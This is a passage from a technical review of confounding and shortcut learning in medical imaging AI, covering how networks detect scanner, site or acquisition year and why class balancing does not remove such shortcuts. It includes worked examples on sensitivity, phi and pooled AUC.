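For the year of preparation, the team compared slides made two calendar years apart, so the classes were at least 365 days apart. An institute in Heidelberg and one in Kiel had enough dated slides for five such comparisons.

| Institute | Years compared | Balanced accuracy, single tiles | Balanced accuracy, whole slides | 95% confidence interval, whole slides |
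|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heidelberg | 2015 and 2017 | 54.1% | 56.1% | 52.7–59.5% |
| Heidelberg | 2016 and 2018 | 56.5% | 63.2% | 53.4–73.0% |
| Kiel | 2014 and 2016 | 69.0% | 82.0% | 76.4–87.6% |
| Kiel | 2015 and 2017 | 66.6% | 83.5% | 80.9–86.1% |
| Kiel | 2016 and 2018 | 52.7% | 56.7% | 52.6–60.7% |

The gap is about two years in every row, but some pairs of years are far easier to distinguish than others. Schmitt and colleagues suggest two causes. Tissue and dyes presumably degrade gradually, while preparation changes abruptly, for example when a laboratory introduces a new staining protocol. Steady fading alone should make the three Kiel comparisons about equally hard. A single change of protocol in Kiel around the end of 2015 would fit much better, because it would separate 2014 from 2016 and 2015 from 2017, but not 2016 from 2018. That date is only an inference from the table, and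 the study did not measure fading and preparation separately.

An accuracy of 56% is hard to distinguish from guessing, though 82% or 83% is not. Some test sets may have had as few as ten slides per class, so getting one more slide right or wrong would change the balanced accuracy by five percentage points. The confidence intervals largely miss this uncertainty because they come from repeating the training five times, which mainly measures the randomness of training. However, the team deliberately kept the training short to find only the most prominent traces, and longer training might have found more.

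Institutes and scanners were easier to recognise than years. The networks identified a slide's institute, out of four, with 97.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. All of these slides went through the same type of scanner, so the differences most likely arose in the laboratory. To isolate the scanner's effect, the team scanned the same 54 slides from Friedrichshafen on both a Zeiss and a Hamamatsu machine and matched the resolution. The networks identified the scanner with 100% accuracy, even from single tiles.

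The networks also distinguished patients aged 48 or younger from those over 78 with a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. Skin changes with age, so this difference is biological, but a model could still use it as a shortcut.

Staining differences can affect even large models trained on slides from many laboratories. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for 14 types of soft tissue tumour on slides from one London hospital. They then tested them on slides mostly from 73 other hospitals, scanned with the same model of scanner. Average accuracy per tumour type fell from 82% to 47% for an ordinary network, and from 93% to 87% for TITAN, a model pretrained on a large and varied collection of slides. The second set of slides also came from different patients, so staining may not account for the whole drop.

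### Scanner settings from a single MRI slice

An MRI scan can reveal acquisition settings as well as the make of the scanner. In *Reverse Engineering Breast MRIs*, Konz and Mazurowski (2023) trained one network to predict 12 of these settings from a single slice. They used 14,000 slices from a Duke University collection of 922 patients, scanned over more than a decade, and tested the network on patients left out of training. Every patient had breast cancer, so the network could not have relied on differences between sick and healthy women.

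| Setting | Possible values | Correct predictions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scanner manufacturer | 2 | 99.7% |
| Magnetic field strength | 5 | 98.2% |
| Scanner model | 8 | 97.8% |
| Type of contrast agent | 6 | 84.7% |
| Slice thickness | 21 | 76.7% |
| Field of view | 27 | 51.2% |

The network also estimated two timing settings with an average error below 1%. Thickness and field of view seem harder to estimate partly because the dataset divides these continuous quantities into many narrow categories, and the network's wrong answers were often close to the correct values.

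Some of these scores may overstate how well the network can read settings from the image. Some values are much more common than others, and some settings are correlated, so recognising the scanner model makes other settings easier to guess. These correlations can't explain all of the results, because the type of contrast agent had little correlation with the other settings, and most combinations of settings in the test set had not occurred in training.

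Hospitals replace scanners and change contrast agents, so a network that recognises these can often narrow down when an image was made, although Konz and Mazurowski did not try to predict the year. Such a network could also help fill in missing acquisition data when the file headers are gone.

### The dataset or hospital behind an image

Dack and Dai trained networks to identify which of four chest X-ray collections, three American and one Spanish, an image came from. They first made the collections uniform, took 100,000 frontal images from each, and kept each patient's images together when splitting the data into training and test sets. They also cropped the images to the lungs and put black patches over the top corners, where most markers appear. Their best network still scored 99.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

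The researchers then removed everything except the lungs, the heart and the large vessels near them, and the score was 99.0%. The COVID-19 experiment above showed that an image's border can be enough to identify its source. Here the border was gone, so cropping it off does not solve the problem.

The same type of network scored 89% on images that showed only the outlines of organs and bones, with no texture or brightness. Differences in body shape, age or posture could explain this, but so could the way the outlines were made, because another network drew them and may trace organs slightly differently on images of different quality. The four collections differ in patients, hospitals, machines and years all at once, so the scores can't be attributed to any one of these.

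Slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that many researchers use to train pathology models, also carry traces of the hospitals they came from. Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, examined 8,579 of these slides from 141 sites. 57 of the sites had supplied slides of only one type of cancer, so a model that recognises one of those sites can identify the cancer type from the site alone.

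The team took two existing large networks, which convert an image into a list of numbers, and trained only a small network to predict the hospital from those numbers. For the 24 largest contributors, accuracy was 70% with the network trained on photographs of everyday objects and 86% with the one trained to classify cancer types on slides from the same atlas.

Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that the cancer network had learned to exploit the hospitals' traces. Its lead still averaged 14 percentage points within single cancer types, so the advantage did not come only from knowing which hospital had supplied which cancer. But the network may have led because training on tissue lets a network describe tissue and stain in more detail than training on everyday objects does, whether or not it used the hospital to classify cancers.

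### Diet from knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), of Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, tried to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer, which an X-ray cannot show. They used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 people from five sites in a US osteoarthritis study, along with what these people had said about their diet. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports that their networks predicted avoidance of refried beans with an AUC of 0.63 and avoidance of beer with an AUC of 0.73.

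The most likely explanation is that diet was correlated with things the X-rays reveal, such as where they were taken, and not that eating beans changes the knee. In separate work, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted the clinical centre from the same study's knee X-rays with over 95% accuracy and found that patients differed considerably between centres. A network that recognises the centre therefore has some information about anything that varies between centres, which may include diet.

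Part of the AUC for beer could come from the patient's sex, age or body weight rather than from the machine. Men and women differ in both their knees and their drinking habits, and so do younger and older people.

The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. When the researchers tried to remove one unwanted cue, the networks learned another they had previously ignored. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* lists the manufacturer and the site among the variables the researchers removed. Balancing a dataset by manufacturer might therefore not stop a model from using the year.

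Such experiments show that a network can learn to recognise the year an image was made, but Hill and his co-authors point out that a network trained to recognise a disease will not necessarily use that information. The same limit applies to the experiments on slides, MRI scans and chest X-rays.

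## Confounding and class imbalance are different faults

A model that uses the acquisition period to make a diagnosis is not always wrong to do so. The period misleads it when three things are true:

1. In the training data, some periods contain a larger share of diseased cases than others.
2. The period leaves traces in the image from which a model can recognise it.
3. Among the patients on whom doctors use the model, this link between period and disease is absent or different.

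Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give a mathematical form to the link and the traces. They treat an image as a combination of features that the disease causes and features that reveal which group the patient belongs to. Their groups are mostly defined by age, sex or race, but Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, point out that marks left by different equipment fit the same scheme. With the acquisition period as the group, a dataset is unbiased if

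P(d | disease features, period features) = P(d | disease features)

where *d* is the diagnosis. If this equation fails, even a perfectly trained model will use the period, because doing so lowers its error on the data. A better training run does not help.

How much the period can affect a prediction depends on how well the image reveals it:

P(d | x) = Σ<sub>t</sub> P(d | x, t) P(t | x)

The last factor is the probability of each period *t* given the image *x*. If this probability is the same for every image, a model has to treat all periods alike.

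Jones and Glocker tested this idea on eleven combinations of dataset and group, such as men and women in a chest X-ray collection. In each, they relabelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. The false labels did significant harm only where a separate network could recognise the group from the image with an AUC above 0.9. That fits the theory, but all six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and the other five were photographs of skin or the retina, so the type of image or the size of the dataset could explain part of the difference.

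Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the setting where doctors will use the model and asking whether the link would still exist there. Older people have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, so a model that estimates age from a brain scan is using a legitimate clue. A link to an acquisition period is usually easy to judge, since no new mammogram will date from 2015. Such a link can survive only through something that outlasts the period, such as an old machine that is still running.

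### A scanner that serves a high-risk clinic

Suppose a hospital uses one scanner for its high-risk clinic and another for everyone else, and will continue to do so. The scanner is linked to the disease and can be identified from the image. Because that link will persist after deployment, a model that uses the scanner to predict disease will be about as accurate on new patients as it was on the test set.

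Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied a similar case in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, which describes the hip fracture model mentioned earlier. Hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, while the X-ray alone gave 0.78. The researchers then chose healthy comparison cases that were increasingly similar to the fracture cases.

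| Test cases matched by | AUC of the image model |
|---|---:|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The unmatched figure correctly describes how well the model ranks patients at a hospital that keeps ordering X-rays in the same way. But the doctor already has much of the information the model contributes, and may count it twice.

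Suppose 20% of the high-risk clinic's patients have cancer, compared with 2% of other patients, so the odds in the clinic are about twelve times as high. A model recognises the clinic's scanner, finds nothing else in the image that changes the risk, and returns 20%. If a radiologist assumes this figure reflects the image alone, and then raises the odds twelvefold because the patient comes from the high-risk clinic, the radiologist's estimate will be 75%.

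Badgeley and colleagues used a formula to simulate a doctor who treats the model's score and the other data as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a single model trained on all the data. This difference is small, but AUC measures only how well patients are ranked, and double counting mainly distorts the predicted probabilities. The model is also of little use within the clinic, where the scanner raises every patient's score by the same amount.

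Some researchers object to any correction for confounders in predictive models. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, argue that confounding is a concept for estimating causes, and that an association can be useful for prediction whether or not it is causal. They trained models on 90,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who smoked. Subtracting the effect of age from the data made the predictions worse in every comparison, including when the test group was older or younger than the training group.

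This is a good argument for keeping age. But the experiment changed only the ages of the people tested, and presumably left the relation between age and smoking largely unchanged. It does not show that a model should keep a clue like the bright line in the Gdansk mammograms, which has no relation to cancer once a technician realigns the collimator. Dockès and colleagues themselves count a change of acquisition device among the causes of failure on new patients.

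### A disease that changes its appearance

Images of a disease can also change because the disease itself changes. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) call this a manifestation shift and distinguish it from an acquisition shift, in which the machine or its settings alter the image.

Suppose women in the invented dataset came to the hospital later in the course of their illness in 2013 than in 2022, so the 2013 cancers are larger. Size is a real sign of cancer, so a model that relies on it has not learned a shortcut, but it may still miss small tumours in new patients. This failure would occur even if the normal images came from the same years as the cancers, so it doesn't require a link between period and diagnosis.

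The two kinds of change often come together. A hospital that buys a sharper detector may start to find smaller tumours, so its earlier and later cancer images differ in both tumour size and image quality. Castro and colleagues warn that correcting for a manifestation shift requires strong assumptions. Jones and colleagues add that datasets with different causes of bias can look identical, so telling them apart requires knowing how the hospital worked at the time.

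### A visible period that is unrelated to the diagnosis

A model can't learn a change of machine as a shortcut if the change is unrelated to the diagnosis, but the change can still affect the model's results in use. The software upgrade described earlier tripled an AI system's recalls in breast screening, even though software version was not linked to cancer in the training data.

A model may also ignore a period or machine that is linked to the diagnosis if the signs of disease are strong enough. Badgeley and colleagues repeated their matching test on another group's hip fracture model, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on in that dataset, which weakens the evidence, but the result still shows that hip fracture models need not depend on such clues.

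### Drift and two meanings of "temporal bias"

Drift is the ordinary change in patients, equipment and practice after the data were collected. A dataset whose cancers and normal images all date from 2013 would be out of date but not confounded by period, while one with normal images from January and cancers from June of the same year could be recent and badly confounded. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* calls drift "temporal bias" and recommends measuring it by comparing a model's performance on historical and current data.

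Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, use the same term for a different fault, studying patients only at a late point on the way to a diagnosis. Their historical example is Lyme disease, which begins with a tick bite, continues with a ring-shaped rash and later causes arthritis. The researchers who first described it in 1976 looked only at people who already had arthritis. They found the link to the rash but missed the link to the bite.

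Yuan and colleagues also trained models to predict childbirth from insurance claims. The models used one month of records from three months before each birth, when the women were well into pregnancy, and did well on test records chosen in the same way. They did much worse when they used January records to predict births throughout the year. Many of the women who gave birth in the autumn or winter were not yet pregnant in January or had only just conceived. A complex neural network did better than a simpler statistical model on the first test but worse on the second.

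The equivalent in imaging would be a dataset whose cancers are all advanced. The cancer images could come from the same machine and the same week as the normal ones, so matching the dates would not help.

### Why copying the cancers leaves the date rule intact

Class imbalance need not affect what the cases of a disease look like, and if it doesn't, the correction is simple. Dockès and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule can adjust a trained model's probabilities to a new disease rate:

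corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of disease in use / odds of disease in training)

In the invented dataset, the odds of cancer are 1 to 10. If 1% of the women in a screening programme have cancer, the odds there are 1 to 99. A score of 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1, then becomes odds of 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUC.

No such formula corrects for the link between diagnosis and acquisition period. In the invented dataset, the rule "before 2021 means cancer" has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 100%. A random cancer image is from the earlier period and a random normal image from the later one with a probability of 0.8. Otherwise both are from the later period and tie, so the AUC is 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.90.

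Now suppose the team balances the classes by including each cancer ten times. The dataset then has 1,600 early cancers, 400 recent ones and 2,000 normal images. The rule flags 1,600 of the 2,000 cancers and still flags no normal images, so sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't change. Giving each cancer ten times as much weight in training has the same effect.

The *phi coefficient* measures the link itself. It is a correlation between two yes-or-no variables and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no link. If *p* and *q* are the numbers of cancers and normal images before 2021, and *r* and *s* the numbers of cancers and normal images from 2021 on, then

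φ = (ps − qr) / √[(p + q)(r + s)(p + r)(q + s)]

| Version of the dataset | Early cancers | Early normals | Recent cancers | Recent normals | Phi | AUC of the date rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As collected | 160 | 0 | 40 | 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each cancer included ten times | 1,600 | 0 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Normals cut at random to 200 | 160 | 0 | 40 | 200 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
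| Normals spread evenly over the ten years | 160 | 1,600 | 40 | 400 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The last version is as imbalanced as the original, but the date is useless for predicting cancer.

Phi falls from 0.89 to 0.82 because balancing changes how many cases are in each class and each period, not because it weakens the shortcut. For a yes-or-no rule, phi equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, multiplied by a factor that depends on these counts. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 0.8 in both versions.

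Balancing can even increase how much a model's error falls when it learns the date. In the original data, calling every image normal gives a 9% error rate, and the date rule gives 2%. After the copying, the rates are 50% and 10%, so learning the date removes 40 percentage points of error instead of 7. Balancing also increases the benefit of learning real signs of cancer, so it doesn't favour the shortcut over them, but it does nothing to stop a model from learning the shortcut. A published pipeline for thermal breast images balanced its classes and remained confounded.

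### Balancing real mammograms

*A Comparison of Techniques for Class Imbalance in Deep Learning Classification* (2022) tested the usual remedies on mammograms. Class weighting makes errors on the rare class count for more, over-sampling shows the rare images more often, and under-sampling randomly discards common ones. The researchers trained the same type of network with and without each remedy. Two of their datasets were CMMD, the Chinese collection described earlier, and VinDr-Mammo, which has 20,000 images from two hospitals in Vietnam. The AUCs on held-back images from the same dataset were as follows.

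| Training data | Malignant images | No balancing | Weighting | Over-sampling | Under-sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VinDr-Mammo | 5% | 0.757 | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.691 |
| CMMD | 70% | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.719 | 0.690 |

None of the remedies improved the AUC on the first two datasets. On a third, private dataset, weighting raised it from 0.776 to 0.786 and over-sampling lowered it to 0.762. Under-sampling did worst on VinDr-Mammo, where it removed about 90% of the training images.

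Balancing mostly shifted the scores relative to the threshold. Without it, the VinDr-Mammo model found 0.4% of the malignant cases at the standard threshold of 0.5, although its AUC was the highest in the row. Over-sampling raised the share found to 26%. The study concludes that choosing a new threshold after training may often be enough.

Results on unfamiliar datasets were inconsistent. Most models trained on CMMD scored close to 0.5 on the private and Vietnamese images, but over-sampling raised the scores to 0.614 and 0.667. For models trained on the private dataset, over-sampling was the worst of these options on three of four test sets. The researchers suggest that one reason for the poor transfer is that CMMD's images all came from a single make of machine. The difference between CMMD's two branches could be another reason, but the researchers did not test for confounding.

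Inserting artificial lesions into benign images worked better. For models trained on the private dataset, it raised the AUC by 0.06 on VinDr-Mammo and 0.07 on CMMD compared with the next best method. It may have helped that the new "cancers" came from the same machines and years as the benign images. The gains were much less consistent for models trained on VinDr-Mammo. The networks date from 2022 and were trained from scratch on a few thousand to 16,000 images, so their AUCs are no guide to current models, but the arithmetic of balancing is the same.

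### Overlap and the empty cell

The invented dataset has no normal mammograms from before 2021. It therefore lacks overlap, and copying images cannot supply it.

Suppose the early cancers have an average brightness of 130, the recent cancers 120 and the recent normal images 100. Comparing the recent images suggests that cancer adds 20, and comparing the cancers suggests that the old machine adds 10. If the old machine brightened normal breasts as much as cancerous ones, early normal images would average 110. If it brought every image to 130, brightness would be no sign of cancer on that machine. The dataset has no early normal images, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

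Confounding would be worse without the 40 recent cancers, because the data would show only one difference of 30 between the classes, and any split of that difference between the effects of cancer and machine would fit equally well.

The same problem affects a network that uses patterns instead of averages. Suppose a faint grain occurs in all the cancer images from the early period and nowhere else in the dataset. The grain could be a trace of the old machine, in which case the missing normal images from that machine would have it too, or a sign of a kind of tumour that has since become rare. A model that treats the grain as evidence of cancer is wrong in the first case and right in the second, but it fits all 2,200 images in both. More data of the same kind would not help. A method can distinguish the two cases only with an assumption, such as that the machine affects all images alike, or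 with information from outside the dataset.

Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, built this limit into their software. They compared 27 collections of brain scans in pairs to find out whether measurements differed because of how each collection was made or who was in it. Their method first selects people of similar age, sex and continent from both collections, and returns no answer if there are too few. It returned no answer for 242 of 351 pairs. In one pair, one collection contained only women and the other only men. A conventional method, which extrapolates from one group to the other, gave an answer for such pairs too and usually reported no difference.

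The same problem occurs with batches of laboratory samples. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, which covers genetic measurements, describes designs with only one experimental condition per batch as extreme but not uncommon. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications* describes clinical studies in which batch and biology coincided completely. The models in those studies reached high accuracy in training, and researchers later abandoned the data as useless.

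A nearly empty cell is hardly better than an empty one. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* used one source in which 447 of 449 masses were malignant and another, Emory University, in which 27 of 103 were. The study tested its models on each source separately. If someone pooled the two for training, the rule "first source means malignant" would have a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 97% and a phi of 0.82. Both sources would contain both classes, but only two images would represent benign masses from the first source.

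### How few rare cases make confounding worse

Although imbalance and confounding are different faults, a shortage of rare cases makes shortcuts more likely. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, show this with a feature that has nothing to do with the disease and is present in half of all images. The chance that all *n* rare cases have it is (½)<sup>n</sup>, and the chance that none of them has it is the same. The probability that the feature is constant across the rare class is therefore

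(½)<sup>n</sup> + (½)<sup>n</sup> = 2<sup>1−n</sup>

If a feature is present in half of all images, the probability that it is constant across the rare cases by chance is 1 with one case, 1/16 with five and 1/512 with ten. A network may be able to pick up thousands of features. If there were 10,000 independent ones, about 20 would be constant across ten rare cases by chance. With the 40 recent cancers in the invented dataset, the probability for each feature is about one in 550 billion.

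A feature that appears in every cancer image also appears in about half the normal images, so alone it gives an AUC of only about 0.75. More normal images help show that this feature is useless, but they don't help much against a feature that is rare in normal images, such as a copyright mark.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same machine often share traces of acquisition. Suppose 20 cancer images come from three machines, and each machine leaves a certain mark on either all of its images or none. The formula should then use 3 instead of 20, and the probability that the cancer images all have the mark or all lack it rises from about one in 500,000 to one in four.

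Chance links of this kind disappear as the rare class grows, but a link caused by the collection window remains. With ten times as many cancers from 2013 to 2020, the date rule would be at least as accurate as before.

Hackstein and Bender also created a deliberate link between hospital and class. They selected images from Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph node tissue images from several hospitals, so that a hospital trait occurred in 90% of the rare class and 10% of the common class. They kept the rare class at 100 images and gradually increased the number of images in the common class. To measure reliance on the hospital, they averaged accuracy over the four combinations of class and hospital trait.

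The result was worst when the two classes had equal numbers of images. In that case, the network relied partly on colour saturation, which reflected the hospital. The result improved when the common class had moderately more images, then worsened again at 30 common images for each rare one. Balancing the classes therefore did not protect against confounding here. The balanced dataset was also the smallest, with only 200 images, which is probably why the features were poor. At every ratio, the hospital trait alone would have given an AUC of 0.90.

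Their proposed correction uses counterfactual images. A program alters an image just enough to make the classifier change its answer, and an expert then labels the altered image. If the expert's diagnosis changes too, the classifier was using a real sign of disease; otherwise, it was using something irrelevant. The researchers then train the classifier further on the original images and the newly labelled ones.

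The scores below are for Camelyon17. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. Focal loss is an existing method that gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong.

| Rare images | Common images per rare one | F1, no balancing | F1, balanced batches | F1, focal loss | F1, counterfactuals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10 | 86.9% | 87.8% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
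| 100 | 30 | 85.3% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| 200 | 10 | 92.0% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 93.6% |
| 200 | 30 | 90.2% | 91.5% | 90.9% | 91.5% |

The correction's gain over balanced batches was more than four percentage points with 100 rare images, but one point or less with 200. Doubling the dataset and using balanced batches worked about as well as correcting the smaller dataset.

These scores do not show that the method removes confounding by hospital, because Hackstein and Bender had removed the hospital link from the data for this comparison. The "expert" was another model, trained on better data. A human expert would have to judge artificially altered tissue, and experts had overlooked the bright line in the Gdansk mammograms.

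*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports a case in which imbalance is useful. The minority in this case is made up of examples that contradict a shortcut, rather than cases of a rare diagnosis. Once a network handles the majority correctly, the majority examples produce almost no error, so the minority examples cause most of the changes to its weights. The imbalance helped two-layer networks get past the shortcut on simple tasks with two possible answers, but it hurt one-layer networks.

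In the invented dataset, the 40 recent cancers could act as such exceptions, because the date rule misses all of them. Training on them would push a model to learn what cancer looks like on the new machine. But it would not push the model to stop treating the old machine as a sign of cancer, since only early normal images are exceptions to that pattern. Even a few exceptions of both kinds may not be enough, as the experiment with X-rays of children and adults showed.

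## What the confound does to accuracy on new patients

Suppose a team trains a network on the invented dataset, and the network flags all 160 cancers from before 2021 because it recognises the look of the old machine's images. For the 40 recent cancers it can use only the lesion, and it finds 60% of them, or 24. In total it detects 184 of the 200 cancers, so the team reports a sensitivity of 92%. But the hospital now examines everyone on the new machine, so the sensitivity for new patients is 60%.

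The reported figure is an average over the two periods, where *w* is the share of test cancers from the earlier one:

reported sensitivity = w × s<sub>early</sub> + (1 − w) × s<sub>recent</sub> = 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92%

For new patients *w* is zero. Of every 100 women with cancer, the network misses 40, while the report leads doctors to expect eight.

The network would make the opposite error on images from the old machine. If the hospital still used that machine in a mobile unit, the network would flag every healthy woman examined there. The test can't detect this error because it includes no normal images from the old machine.

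The 60% may be lower than it needed to be, because the network learns what cancer looks like mainly from the recent cases, and there are at most 40 of those.

### Why a random split hides the fault

A random test set with a fifth of the images would contain about 40 cancers, 32 of them early and 8 recent. The training set has the same four-to-one ratio, so the expected sensitivity is again 92%. Repeating the split or adding more data of the same kind narrows the margin of error around 92% but doesn't correct the estimate for new patients.

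The tuning set has the same mix, so it also misleads the team during development. Suppose a second network doesn't use the machine as a cue and finds 75% of the cancers in both periods. In new patients, it would miss 25 of every 100 cancers, while the first network would miss 40. But on the tuning set, the first network would find 92% of the cancers and the second 75%, so a team comparing them there would discard the better one.

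Reporting results for the recent cancers separately would expose the problem, but only roughly, because the test set contains just eight of them. If the true sensitivity were 60%, the model could easily detect anywhere from three to seven by chance.

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) created a fault of this kind with real chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They selected the images so that every enlarged heart was in a front-to-back view and every normal chest in a back-to-front view, without altering any pixels or labels. Training looked normal, and accuracy reached 97.9% on validation images with the same link between view and diagnosis. When they swapped the views in the test data, accuracy fell to about 40%. The view may not fully explain the drop, because a front-to-back X-ray magnifies the heart's shadow and can make a healthy heart look enlarged.

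A strong confound can also hide differences between models. Toufah and colleagues had planned to compare several models on the Saudi mammograms, in which image size reveals the class. They expected that if they had not checked the files first, every model would have scored close to 1.0 and the comparison would have been reproducible but meaningless. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) uses a public collection in which almost all the tumour-free images come from one source. A high score on a random split of that collection could reflect the tumour, the source or both.

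Classifiers built on large pretrained networks can learn such shortcuts too, as *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out.

### American and British mammograms

The fullest study of these effects in mammography is *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, by Trevor Tsue and colleagues. They trained a network on 120,112 exams from Washington University in St. Louis, taken from 2008 to 2017, and 16,693 exams from OPTIMAM, a UK collection, taken from 2011 to 2015. The UK exams made up 12% of the training data but 62% of the cancers. In the test set, 0.9% of the US screening exams and 31.4% of the UK screening exams showed cancer. The US percentage is the natural rate, while the UK collection was deliberately enriched with cancer cases.

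The team first looked at view markers, the letters in the corner of a mammogram that indicate the side and the angle. They blanked out the breast and trained a network on the markers alone. It reached an AUC of 0.691 on the US exams and 0.542 on the UK ones. In the US data, 2.6% of the training images without a marker showed cancer, compared with 1.2% of those with one, and Tsue and colleagues attribute the score to this difference. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a rule that uses only the presence of a marker would have an AUC of about 0.59, based on the test set's image counts. The comparison is rough because those counts include diagnostic exams, but the network may also have used the style or position of the markers.

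For all later models, the team removed everything outside the breast from the images. They trained the original model on the data as collected, a second on cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from the two countries, and a third on data balanced the same way but without diagnostic exams. The models' AUCs were as follows:

| Test exams | Original | Countries balanced | Balanced, screening exams only |
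|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screening, US and UK pooled | 0.945 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| Screening, US | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| Screening, UK | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Screening, US, older scanner | 0.913 | 0.886 | 0.925 |
| Screening, US, newer scanner | 0.806 | 0.843 | 0.860 |
| Screening, UK, older scanner | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.919 |
| Screening, UK, newer scanner | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.882 |
| Diagnostic, US | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.809 |
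| Diagnostic, UK | 0.745 | 0.764 | 0.743 |
| Screening and diagnostic, US | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.862 |

The original model had an AUC of 0.945 on the pooled screening exams, but only 0.838 in one country and 0.892 in the other. Tsue and colleagues call this the AUC paradox. Across the three models, the pooled AUC falls while the AUC for US screening rises, so a team choosing by pooled AUC would pick the model that does worst in both countries. The US test set has only 102 screening cancers and the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

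The team also checked whether the original model had used the country. That model gave higher scores to UK exams than to US ones, whether or not they showed cancer. A separate network could identify the country from an image with an AUC of 0.954. A simple classifier given only the cancer model's internal features still identified the country with an AUC of 0.872. After balancing, this fell to 0.692, so the second model retained some information about the country, but much less.

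### How a pooled AUC can exceed both of its parts

The paradox arises because a pooled AUC also compares positive and negative cases from different groups, as *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) explains. Let *P<sub>i</sub>* be the number of cancers from source *i*, *N<sub>j</sub>* the number of non-cancers from source *j*, and *P* and *N* the totals. Then

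AUC<sub>pooled</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> (P<sub>i</sub>N<sub>j</sub> / PN) × AUC<sub>ij</sub>

where AUC<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that a random cancer from source *i* scores higher than a random non-cancer from source *j*. The pooled AUC is therefore the average of the AUCs for each pairing of sources, weighted by the pairing's share of all pairs.

The screening test set had 102 cancers and 11,491 non-cancers from the US, and 590 cancers and 1,290 non-cancers from the UK, which gives 8.8 million pairs of one cancer and one non-cancer. The shares in the next table are calculated from these counts. The AUCs marked "≈" are calculated from the published AUCs and difference between the two mixed pairings, which was 0.367 for the original model and 0.092 after balancing.

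| Cancer from | Non-cancer from | Share of pairs | AUC, original | AUC, countries balanced |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UK | US | 76.7% | ≈ 0.98 | ≈ 0.93 |
| US | US | 13.3% | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| UK | UK | 8.6% | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| US | UK | 1.5% | ≈ 0.61 | ≈ 0.84 |

About 77% of the pairs compare a UK cancer with a US non-cancer, a comparison that a radiologist in St. Louis never has to make. Tsue and colleagues call these exams the *bias-aligned subset* because the country suggests the right diagnosis. The *bias-conflicting subset* is the US cancers and UK non-cancers, for which the country suggests the wrong diagnosis. On this subset the original model was not much better than chance, but it contributes so few pairs that even an AUC of zero would have lowered the pooled AUC by only 0.009.

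A predictor that used only the country would have a calculated AUC of 0.88 on this test set. This is higher than the original model's AUC on the US exams, where the country provides no information.

In the invented dataset, 80% of the pairs match an early cancer image with a recent normal one. If a network always ranks the early cancer image higher, and its AUC among recent images is 0.80, its pooled AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.96.

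Tsue and colleagues also derived the size of the effect for a simple case. Two sources have the same AUC, with normally distributed scores, and the model adds a constant *m* to every score from the second source. Let *a* be the distance between the average scores of sick and healthy cases, *p*<sub>1</sub> the share of all positives that come from the second source, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share of all negatives. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the difference between the pooled AUC and the separate ones is

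p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) [Φ((a + m)/√2) − Φ(a/√2)] − p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) [Φ(a/√2) − Φ((a − m)/√2)]

The first term is the gain from pairs that the added constant helps to rank correctly, and the second is the loss from pairs that it helps to rank incorrectly. In one simulation, 20% of cases were positive in one source and 80% in the other, and *m* was very large. The AUC was 0.70 within each source and 0.85 when the sources were pooled.

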